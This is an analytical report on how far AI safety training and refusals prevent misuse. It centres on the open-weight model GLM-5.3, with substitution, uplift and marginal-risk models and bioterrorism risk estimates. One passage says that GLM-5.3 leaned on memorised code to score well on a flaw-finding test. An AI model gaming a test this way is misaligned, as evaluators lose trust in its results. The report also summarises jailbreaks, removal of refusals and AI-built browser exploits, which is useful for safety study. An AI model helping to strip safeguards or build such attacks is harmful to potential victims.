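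*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Z.ai published the weights about two weeks later and that altered versions appeared online within days. The model is too large to run on a laptop, but users can rent the data-centre hardware it needs.

In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best American models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on September 29, reports Anthropic's tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and withheld it from general release because of its skill at hacking.

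| Test | Evaluator and scoring | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Anthropic, complete exploits per attempt | 50 of 410 (12.2%) | Claude Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 (13.7%) |
| Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | Anthropic | 4% | Claude Mythos Preview, 6% |
| ExploitBench | CAISI, best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US score, 100% |
| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | Best US score, 44.4% |

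GLM-5.3 looks nearly equal to its rival in Anthropic's figures but far behind in CAISI's. As Vonk points out, the two evaluators count success differently. They also compared GLM-5.3 with different rivals, Anthropic with a model from the spring and CAISI with the best American result it had. GLM-5.3 can be close to April's leading model and well short of September's. The difference of six exploits between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is also small enough to be due to chance.

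Two demonstrations came closer to real use. In one, an Anthropic researcher spent less than an hour directing GLM-5.3, which worked for a day on a copy of a popular browser. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files. In the other, a smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40.

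### How much the refusals held back

Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They describe GLM-5.3 as having no meaningful safeguards. However, the released model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests when they were made plainly. After Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove its refusals, the model refused only 2% to 12% and did no worse on science questions. Safety training therefore lowered compliance with plain harmful requests by at least 78 percentage points, but someone with some skill and a modest budget could undo this large effect.

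The contrast with Claude does not show that Anthropic trains its models better. The Claude models in the comparison had external safeguards, and two of the three techniques need access that Anthropic's customers don't have. The remaining technique succeeded in 64% of 50 runs on GLM-5.3 (95% interval about 50% to 76%) and failed on Claude, but that failure could be due to Claude's refusals, a filter or both.

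Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Vonk notes that Anthropic publishes no weights, that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and that the report ends by asking governments to test the model's successors. This is a reason to look for outside confirmation, and there is some for the model's ability. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had completed none of the challenges in the suite of long attacks that Irregular gave it.

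Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular tested the official version of GLM-5.3, with its safety training intact, and the model refused none of the 13 tasks. In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, the model drew on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined, though in some of those runs the memorised code only supported a finding the model had already made. Still, a high score on well-known code may overstate how well the model would find flaws in software that wasn't in its training data.

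Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested a scenario closer to an actual crime. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and in the meantime an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information public at the time. It compromised all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. As in Anthropic's demonstration, a victim would only have had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer.

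The six successes are not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27. The $1,000 figure also excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, and a similar amount on attacks on Chrome, all of which failed.

The researchers described their work as a security exercise, and neither the model nor any company hosting it refused or intervened. This is the most useful detail for estimating what safety training prevents. For a request worded like that, c0 and c1 in the misuse formula are about equal, so removing the refusals would not have helped an attacker. If a criminal repeats Epoch's attack with an ordinary copy of GLM-5.3, the incident will show that the release added to harm, but not how much harm refusals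 prevent, because they prevented none in that case.

### The dispute over what followed

On October 6, a little over a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert thought the model had reached the level at which people had expected serious damage, and took its uneventful release as evidence against their warnings. Lambert also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April, because the leak would have increased incidents by speeding up an existing trend but would not have created a new level of danger.

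Lambert had taken the risk seriously beforehand. In April, he conceded in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that the danger to computer systems was far more tangible than earlier worries about open models and biology.

Later in October, software makers disclosed a run of critical flaws, including two in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. Some people called it "Black October". In a second article on October 30, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier claim but was nervous about it. Lambert conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software, and that some safety researchers deserved more credit for predicting a turbulent period.

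The second article's best argument is that a criminal needs more than a software flaw to harm someone. To use the Firefox attack, a criminal must set up a malicious page and get people to visit it before they update their browsers. Each step can fail, and defenders work to prevent all of them. The argument suggests that *p* in the misuse formula, the chance that a useful answer leads to harm, is well below 1 even when the answer is a working attack.

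A month without an attack publicly traced to the model is still weak evidence that the release did little harm. Suppose that criminals had carried out 20 serious attacks with GLM-5.3 by early October, and that each had an independent 5% chance of being publicly traced to the model by then. The chance that nobody would have traced any of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The lack of reports rules out a catastrophe that everyone would have noticed, but it is much weaker evidence against a steady increase in ordinary crime.

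Lambert says that the people who warned about open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that these models would cripple computer infrastructure in ways not seen before. The warnings collected in the article are less specific. Anthropic had written that the consequences "could be severe", without giving a date or an amount. One podcast host called a leak to criminals "an actual disaster" but didn't say what damage would qualify. The two sides had not agreed in advance on how many incidents would settle the question.

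In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues for alarm without relying on a spectacular attack. Criminal hacking is an industry with separate trades, such as selling access to victims' networks and moving the money. No single task is the main bottleneck, so help with many tasks at once could change the industry deeply. Saxe expects criminals to manage teams of AI agents that run on private hardware, where no provider can monitor them, and that break into a network and spread through it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) also reported in June that security researchers feared criminals' costs would fall.

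Saxe's and Lambert's forecasts are hard to tell apart using the early data. The cheaper labour for existing gangs that Saxe expects and the acceleration that Lambert expects would both appear as more attacks of familiar kinds. They differ about how large the increase will be, and measuring the increase requires a comparison trend that nobody has yet constructed.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that criminals will use the models but argues that this does not justify acting before the damage appears. It reasons that hacking might cost billions of dollars, but governments could see it and respond, whereas an AI trying to seize power would hide until it was ready. This argument depends on someone being able to tell which model caused the damage. If other trends obscure an increase in hacking, governments will not know that there is anything to respond to.

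Open models also help defenders, so an estimate of a release's net effect has to subtract the attacks they prevent. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving both the same abilities. The company hosts open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its own use of GLM-5.2 after closed models blocked its requests is a real example. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. If a maintainer fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it, the attacks this prevents don't appear in incident counts. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more.

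### Which models found the October flaws

The wave of disclosures can't simply be counted as harm from open weights. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *The Hackening* that several groups found the PHP flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. Another team heard that a problem was coming and found the same flaw within a night, using a model it described only as "a frontier model". One of the bugs was 14 years old, and someone had noticed it in 2024 but hadn't considered it significant.

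Amazon reported that attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws by October 17, four days before the planned announcement. The attackers could have used a closed model, an open-weight model or no model at all, and knowing who found the flaws for the defenders isn't enough to tell which.

Disclosures also differ from harms, since a disclosure usually comes with a fix, and a rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are searching harder. Website outages that month are hard to classify too, because a count would include both outages caused by criminals and precautionary shutdowns. 4chan stopped accepting posts and several small sites went offline voluntarily while they waited for the PHP update. The Internet Archive shut down briefly after it began to see attacks. Its staff then used Claude to repair old versions of PHP and rehearsed attacks with models running on their own machines, so both closed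 and open models helped with the defence.

The list of reported incidents had grown by the end of November. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, include a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, several breaches of AI companies, and stolen access keys. They do not identify an AI model behind any of these events. They also include a halt to American air traffic that followed a router upgrade, and a global Microsoft 365 outage. Comparing the length of such a list with one from the spring would therefore measure computer problems in general.

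Another reason Binance is a poor indicator, according to Lambert, is that cryptocurrency companies were suffering huge thefts long before these models existed. A single such theft can dominate a year's total losses, so a study that added up the money stolen would find a large effect or none depending on whether one theft happened before or after the release.

Attackers who use open-source AI agents aren't necessarily using an open-weight model, because the agent software can direct a closed one. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That report came before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so the attack can't have been a consequence of their release.

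### Altered models and their downloads

Models altered to remove refusals are easier to count than attacks. The publication Transformer reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 of them in July. Removing refusals is therefore common, but the count doesn't measure how many people use the altered models, because many uploads are compressed copies of the same one or versions of small models that newer ones have surpassed.

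Download counts come closer to measuring use, but they don't measure harm. One person may download the same file repeatedly, and automated systems fetch files without anyone reading the model's output. But one download can serve thousands of people if somebody builds a website on it. Neither figure shows what users asked, so neither measures N in the misuse formula.

One view is that alteration mainly serves legitimate users: novelists who write violent scenes, security staff who study malware, researchers who need a model that answers every test question, and people tired of pointless refusals. This is plausible given the refusals Campbell recorded in the security competition, and because people with lawful reasons greatly outnumber serious criminals.

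That view and the worry about misuse can both be right, since a small minority of users can cause most of the harm. To estimate that harm, researchers would need to survey users or sample their requests, but nobody can collect a full sample from models running on private machines.

### Images that investigators can count

Several of these problems do not arise with synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The image is the harm, or a large part of it, so *p* is effectively 1 and investigators can count the harm without tracing a later crime.

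The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it taken down, studied one dark web forum in 2023. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in one month. Analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 of them criminal under British law. The IWF later reported that the number of AI-generated videos it found rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025.

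The evidence linking such material to open image models is mostly indirect. According to the IWF's 2023 report, offenders could download everything they needed and make unlimited images offline, with no chance of detection. Their discussions of tools and techniques also pointed to open models, chiefly Stable Diffusion. This is good evidence that open models mattered, but because it doesn't link each image to a model, the forum's total can't show what share came from any one release.

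Closed services produce such images too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children in 11 days, more than the forum's total for a month. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Center did not apply the IWF's legal test and projected its figure from a sample. Even so, not every rise in this material can be attributed to open weights.

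The IWF figures also don't isolate the effect of safety training. Early versions of Stable Diffusion came with a separate software filter that users could leave out, and the model itself was not trained to refuse. The harm therefore came from an open release with almost no safety training, and there was no similar release with effective training to compare it with. The IWF has also found offenders retraining models on images of particular victims. In the terms used for gpt-oss, the ability these offenders add is M − A, and refusals in the original model would have had little effect on it.

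The counts also depend on search effort. An analyst who checks a new forum or learns to recognise a new style will find more, even if offenders make no more than before. The jump from 13 videos to 3,440 is probably too large for better searching to explain fully, but better searching could easily explain a rise of 20%. Video models of every kind also improved during those two years, so a study of one release would need the date of each offending file and some trace of the program that made it.

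### What incident databases leave out

For harms without such a visible product, researchers often turn to public databases. The public submits reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them. The OECD's monitor finds incidents in the news automatically. Both are useful collections of examples, but four weaknesses make it hard to measure the effect of a release with them.

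The most basic problem is under-reporting. Companies hide break-ins, and people who have been deceived or humiliated often tell nobody. If a database captures a constant 10% of incidents, it will show the right percentage change after a release, but only a tenth of the additional incidents. The share captured probably changes over time, which would make the percentage change wrong too.

Media attention changes the share of AI-related incidents that get recorded. After Anthropic's warning in September, a reporter covering a break-in was probably more likely to ask whether AI had played a part. The same attack in March might not have entered any AI database. The extra reports make a release look more harmful than it was, and the exaggeration is greatest for the releases that cause the most alarm.

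Many reports don't name the model. A victim can't tell which program wrote a convincing fake message, and a criminal can run an open-weight model under any name. Companies with closed models publish accounts of misuse on their own services and of their own agents' misbehaviour. A database will therefore attribute more incidents to the companies that disclose them, which can make a cautious developer look worse than one that discloses nothing.

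Reporting delays have the opposite effect from media attention. Victims may take months to discover an intrusion and longer to make it public, so counts for the most recent months are lower than they will be a year later. A comparison of October 2026 with October 2025, using records collected in early November 2026, would set a partial count against a nearly complete one.

Statisticians sometimes use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate the total number of cases, including those on neither list. If one database has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 30 appear in both, the standard estimate of the total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30, or 100. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Two databases that rely on the same newspapers violate that assumption, so their overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

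*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) suggests that the US Congress could create a system for reporting AI incidents. The proposal responds to failures that laboratories can observe in their own tests. It would help much less with open-weight models, because Z.ai can't report what people do with copies it never sees. The reports would have to come from victims, police and specialists who investigate computer break-ins, and they would need to record any model files or logs left on the attacker's machine.

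### Predictions made before an attack

After a serious attack, people on every side will probably see it as confirming what they already believed. To prevent this, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues wrote down their expectations beforehand in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Harvard's Belfer Center, October 2026). They study how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, describe two hypothetical scenarios, and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen.

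Predictions of this kind improve on the argument about GLM-5.3, in which one side had to infer what the other had predicted. To be testable, a prediction has to specify what counts as a major attack, what counts as AI having enabled it, and who decides. Without a definition of "enabled", an attack could count as confirming the prediction just because the attacker used a chatbot to translate one email.

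A prediction is relevant to safety training only if it also covers which version of the model the attacker used and what happened when they asked it for help. Without these details, the same attack could support quite different conclusions.

| What investigators find | What it suggests about safety training |
|---|---|
| The attacker used an unaltered model, which never refused | It had no effect on these requests |
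| The attacker used an unaltered model and got round its refusals | It caused some delay but failed to prevent the attack |
| A model refused, and the attacker switched to an altered one that gave essential help | It withheld something useful, but substitution defeated it |
| The attacker used an altered model for help that a search engine would have given | Refusals would have prevented little even if nobody could remove them |

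To fill in such a table, investigators would need the attacker's logs, which OALABS had in the case it examined, and an expert judgement of what the attacker could have done alone. The judgement is harder to obtain because it concerns events that never happened.

A single attack would also be weak evidence of how common such attacks are, and the record would still omit the people whom refusals stopped. Incidents after releases can show how often safety training fails to prevent harm, but an absence of incidents could mean either that the training worked or that nobody tried to cause harm.

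## Calculating harm prevented, allowing for substitutes

Each kind of evidence so far covers only one or two terms of the misuse formula. To estimate a total, researchers have to combine results from different studies and fill the gaps with judgement.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Over a year, users make 10,000 harmful requests of one kind. The model would answer 95% of them without safety training and answers 5% with it. Eighty percent of the answers are good enough to use, and 70% of refused users find equivalent help elsewhere. Every 1,000 useful answers that users could not have replaced lead to one harm.

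| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer answers | 10,000 × (0.95 − 0.05) | 9,000 |
| Fewer useful answers | 9,000 × 0.8 | 7,200 |
| Useful answers not replaced elsewhere | 7,200 × (1 − 0.7) | 2,160 |
| Harms prevented | 2,160 × 0.001 | about 2.2 |

The developer could truthfully say that safety training cut harmful answers by about 95% and that it prevented two harms.

The next table keeps the 7,200 useful answers and varies the two terms that researchers know least about.

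| Refused users who find equivalent help | 1 harm per 10,000 answers | 1 per 1,000 | 1 per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 5.0 | 50 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 95% | 0.04 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.7 |

The largest result is 7,000 times the smallest. Errors in the compliance rates change the estimate far less. If the safety-trained model answered 20% of the requests instead of 5%, the original estimate would fall only from 2.2 harms to 1.8. The compliance rates, which laboratories measure most precisely, therefore add the least to the uncertainty.

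Small changes in the substitution rate matter most when the rate is already high. If the share of refused users who find a substitute rises from 95% to 99%, the share who find none falls from 5% to 1%, and the harm prevented falls by four-fifths. A survey of refused users would need to be very accurate to tell those two cases apart.

The harm rate is also hard to estimate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms is still limited for most risks.

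### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues replace the single harm rate with a chance of success that rises with the time an attacker spends. Their example concerns novices who work alone, have little relevant experience and have less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

The calculation starts with the existing risk, meaning the risk if the developer never releases the assistant. With some of the paper's symbols changed to avoid clashes with the misuse formula, it is

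R = A × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where A is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers persist before giving up, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers.

The developer then repeats the calculation for an assistant that answers everything. Only the success curve changes, from p_none to p_pre, because help lets people get further in the same time. (In its formula for the existing risk, the paper has p_pre where its definitions require p_none.)

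Next, the developer measures how long the safeguards delay attackers. A red team, people the developer pays to attack the system, tries to get answers to a set of dangerous requests and records how long each takes. The developer tests account bans separately. During the main test, it only tells the red team when it would have banned them, then adds the time another team needed to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

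These times give the success curve for the safeguarded assistant:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has had answered, Q is the number per day that an unhindered attacker would make, and E(r) is the extra time spent evading the safeguards. If 30 requests would normally take 30 days and evasion adds another 30 days, the attacker reaches on day 60 the point they would otherwise have reached on day 30. Putting the new curve into the formula for R gives the remaining risk. Subtracting the existing risk gives the uplift, which is the paper's main result.

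The following invented example covers 100 attempts and safeguards that double the time everything takes.

| Attacker gives up after | Attempts | Success with no assistant | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| 12 months | 10 | 2% | 20% | 12% |
| Expected successes | 100 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

The uplift is 1.6 successes (1.8 − 0.2), and the safeguards prevent 2.3 (4.1 − 1.8). They prevent every success by people who would have quit after a month, but only 40% of successes by people who persist for a year. If attackers instead needed only two weeks to find one jailbreak that worked for every request, the safeguards would prevent almost none of the most patient attackers' successes.

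Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if such a jailbreak appears after release and makes every safeguard useless at once. Risk doesn't jump, because attackers need time to finish their attempts. With the paper's example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit. The developer has committed to fixing the problem or restricting access within one month, so it can act in time. This plan would fail for an attack that takes only days, and for an open-weight model, which its developer can't withdraw.

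Most of the inputs are expert judgements, including the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and the chance of success without the assistant. Experts also estimate the success curve for an unsafeguarded assistant and the number of requests per day, drawing on tests of the assistant's abilities. Only the evasion time comes mainly from measurement, and experts adjust even that for illegal tactics that a red team can't try. Clymer and colleagues call the result "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

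They recommend cautious inputs, which suit a release decision but can bias an estimate of harm prevented in either direction. A red team more skilled than real attackers makes the remaining risk look too high and the safeguards less useful than they are. Overestimating the number of attempts inflates every risk estimate in proportion, including the estimate of harm prevented.

The uplift model handles refusals more realistically than the misuse formula, in which each request either gets an answer or doesn't, but it has no separate term for substitution. Taken literally, its equation implies that attackers never give up on the safeguarded assistant, so very strong safeguards could leave them worse off than people with no assistant. A sensible calculation would keep the chance of success at or above what the attacker could achieve with other tools. If those tools include a permissive model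 of equal ability, the safeguards prevent almost no harm.

To separate the effect of safety training from that of classifiers and bans, a developer would have to measure E(r) twice, once with the safety-trained model and once with a helpful-only model, using the same filters both times.

### Marginal risk

The 70% substitution rate in the first example depends on what counts as "elsewhere". If only books and search engines count, perhaps 20% of refused users find equivalent help, and safety training prevents 5.8 harms instead of 2.2. Developers make a similar choice when they calculate marginal risk and decide which existing tools to compare a new model with.

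Kapoor and colleagues applied the idea to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and found too little research to establish how much these models add to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons beyond what existing technology allows. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that the risks of open-weight models should be judged against alternatives such as closed models.

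In November 2026 the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, included the idea in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Under the framework, an open-weight model that outperforms the best closed models would get the most intensive testing before release, and one far behind them would get a simpler evaluation. The framework also states that most current evaluations fail to compare models systematically with such baselines. It cites the January 2025 report for this, so the statement is weak evidence about practice in late 2026. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published between the report and the framework, did compare the model with other open-weight models.

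To find the harm prevented, a developer subtracts the marginal risk of the safety-trained model from that of a version without safety training. The baseline cancels out in this subtraction, whatever it is. Rival models still affect the answer, because users who are refused can turn to them.

### Small steps and rising totals

The main objection to marginal risk is that each release can look harmless compared with the last one while total risk keeps rising. Suppose developers treat a 5% increase in risk as negligible, and each release raises total risk by 5%. After 20 releases, all within that threshold, the risk is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times the original.

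Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, trace the problem to the choice of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline compares each model with a world with only older technology, such as that of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises with every release. Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline to use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparing new models only with existing ones could let risk grow exponentially, and is strictest about open-weight releases because nobody can recall the weights.

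*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also objects on moral grounds, arguing that finding an equally careless laboratory would not excuse one with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic. The post also points out that a developer can get any increase in risk past a marginal test by dividing it into smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% a month together add about 10%.

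A commenter challenged the post's assumption that one developer's marginal risk is roughly the total risk divided by the number of developers. In the commenter's example, each developer has an 80% chance of building a superhuman AI, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of causing catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The post's writer accepted the correction. The correction arguably strengthens the moral objection, though, because it shows that a participant in a disastrous situation can have a tiny marginal effect.

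A more practical reply is that the alternative, an absolute limit on risk, is difficult to use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes one such limit from American aviation guidance, under which the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk sensible in general, partly because the absolute risk from an AI model is so hard to quantify. But they are concerned about companies using a competitor's model as the baseline.

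By October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this kind of comparison, some only implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

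Williams and colleagues argue that matching a competitor's weak safeguards leaves total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. The company must judge the competitor's abilities and safeguards correctly, which is hard from outside. The risk must not grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. That condition clearly fails for bad health advice or encouragement of suicide, because a vulnerable person who uses an assistant with strong safeguards is not looking for one with weak safeguards. Models must also be no more dangerous together than separately, but an attacker could use two models with different strengths.

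Alaga and Chen propose that companies state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai similarly recommends periodically reviewing whether cumulative trends have changed the right threshold for release. These proposals would make rising risk easier to notice, but they don't settle who would have to stop.

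The same difficulty affects estimates of harm prevented, because the effects of separate companies' safety training can't be summed. Suppose that only two models are available, that they are equally able, that misusers would cause 100 harms with help from either, and that effective safety training on both prevents all 100. If one company drops its training, misusers all go to its model and all 100 harms occur. Each company can therefore claim to prevent 100 harms as long as the other keeps its training. But if neither model has safety training, a company that adds it alone prevents nothing. An estimate for one company's training can thus be zero even though adoption across the industry would prevent a great deal of harm.

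### What is known about substitution

The evidence on whether refused users find help elsewhere is mostly anecdotal. The platform for virologists in Anthropic's threat report moved its questions to more permissive models, an attacker in the Talos logs finished a task with an uncensored model, and Hugging Face's defenders switched to GLM-5.2. These cases show that substitution happens, but they can't be used to estimate reliably how often, because people who give up after a refusal leave little trace.

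Researchers have better measurements of whether a substitute exists. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The shorter figure comes from 70 tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, with five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in one 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests, and the networks had no active defenders.

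Cost was no barrier to switching. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. Refusals were hardly a barrier either. DeepSeek's model occasionally declined a task, but AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times.

These results suggest that s, the share of refused users who find equivalent help, depends heavily on what help they want, so a single average would be misleading. For hacking help that an open-weight model already provides, s could approach 1 among people who know how to run such a model. It should be close to 0 for help that only the newest closed models can give, until an open-weight model can give it too.

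AISI tested only hacking, so the gap in biology could be longer or shorter. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so its estimate of the gap is probably slightly too long. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI later estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the best American models by about four months, which suggests that the gap stayed short. But a matching test score shows only that help is available from an open-weight model, and some users who are refused will never look for it.

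### When a refusal buys time

If an equally capable open-weight model arrives five months after a closed one, the closed model's refusals can delay a determined attacker by about five months. The delay prevents the harm permanently if the attacker loses interest, runs out of money or gets caught, or if the opportunity disappears. For example, a plan to disrupt an election is useless after the vote, and an attack on a software flaw fails once users have installed the fix.

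Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model's refusals hold back 2 attacks a month for six months, or 12 in total. A quarter of the attackers give up while they wait, which prevents 3 attacks. Defenders use the time to fix a third of the flaws that the other 9 depend on, which prevents 3 more. The remaining 6 attacks happen later. Counting only the harms during those six months would give 12 attacks prevented, but the correct figure over several years is 6.

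New closed models keep arriving, so the delay repeats. Let h(t) be the number of harms that would occur in month t if everyone could use the best models freely. If misusers always have to wait L months for an open-weight equivalent, this month's harms fall to h(t − L), and the refusals reduce them by

h(t) − h(t − L)

If h grows by 2 harms a month, a lag of seven months means 14 fewer harms this month, and a lag of four months means 8 fewer. The narrowing lag that AISI measured would therefore mean that refusals prevent fewer harms, even if closed models refused as reliably as ever. If h stopped growing, the number of harms prevented would fall to zero within L months, because open-weight models would by then have all the capabilities that mattered.

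AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders with access to the most capable closed systems. They can use these systems to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similarly capable tool. The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders act. Fixing a web browser may take days, but a hospital may run old equipment for years, so a delay of a few months would protect it much less.

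Refusals can also waste some of this time. If a closed model refuses defenders as well as attackers, as happened during Hugging Face's investigation, the defenders may have to wait for the same open-weight model as the attackers. Verified access for defenders would make each month of delay more useful without changing how the model treats anonymous users.

Stronger defences reduce the number of harms with or without safety training. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* lists resilience measures, such as hardening critical infrastructure, as an alternative to relying on safeguards. If defenders use the delay well enough, later refusals will prevent less harm.

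### Catastrophes that have never happened

Investigators could in principle count cases of fraud or ordinary hacking and estimate a harm rate. Nobody can do that for an epidemic started by one person with an engineered virus, because no such attack has occurred.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates this risk by breaking it into six parts: how many people have various levels of training, what share could make a virus, what share would be caught or stopped, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die. The estimates draw on past cases of bioterrorism, similar events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

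Righetti compares today's risk with a scenario where AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps attackers write satisfactory plans. The scenario assumes no new protective measures. Brackets show 90% ranges.

| Estimate | Baseline | With the AI abilities |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer such a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
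| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The reviewers were six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records. Their central estimates are close to Righetti's, but they had seen the analysis first, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than 11 independent estimates would be.

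By Righetti's figures, the scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. This is a rough upper limit on what safety training could prevent, since other measures would stop some attacks and other models could provide the refused help. If refusals removed a tenth of the added risk, they would prevent 1,200 expected deaths a year. These figures are averages. Nearly every year would have no deaths from such an attack, and a very rare one might have millions.

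Experience would therefore correct a wrong estimate very slowly. With a 1% annual chance of an epidemic, the probability of ten years without one is 90%. With a 0.15% chance, it is 98.5%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore raise the odds of the lower estimate, relative to the higher one, by only about 9%. For events this rare, the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far is likewise extremely weak evidence of safety. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes further, arguing that it should not be taken as evidence of safety.

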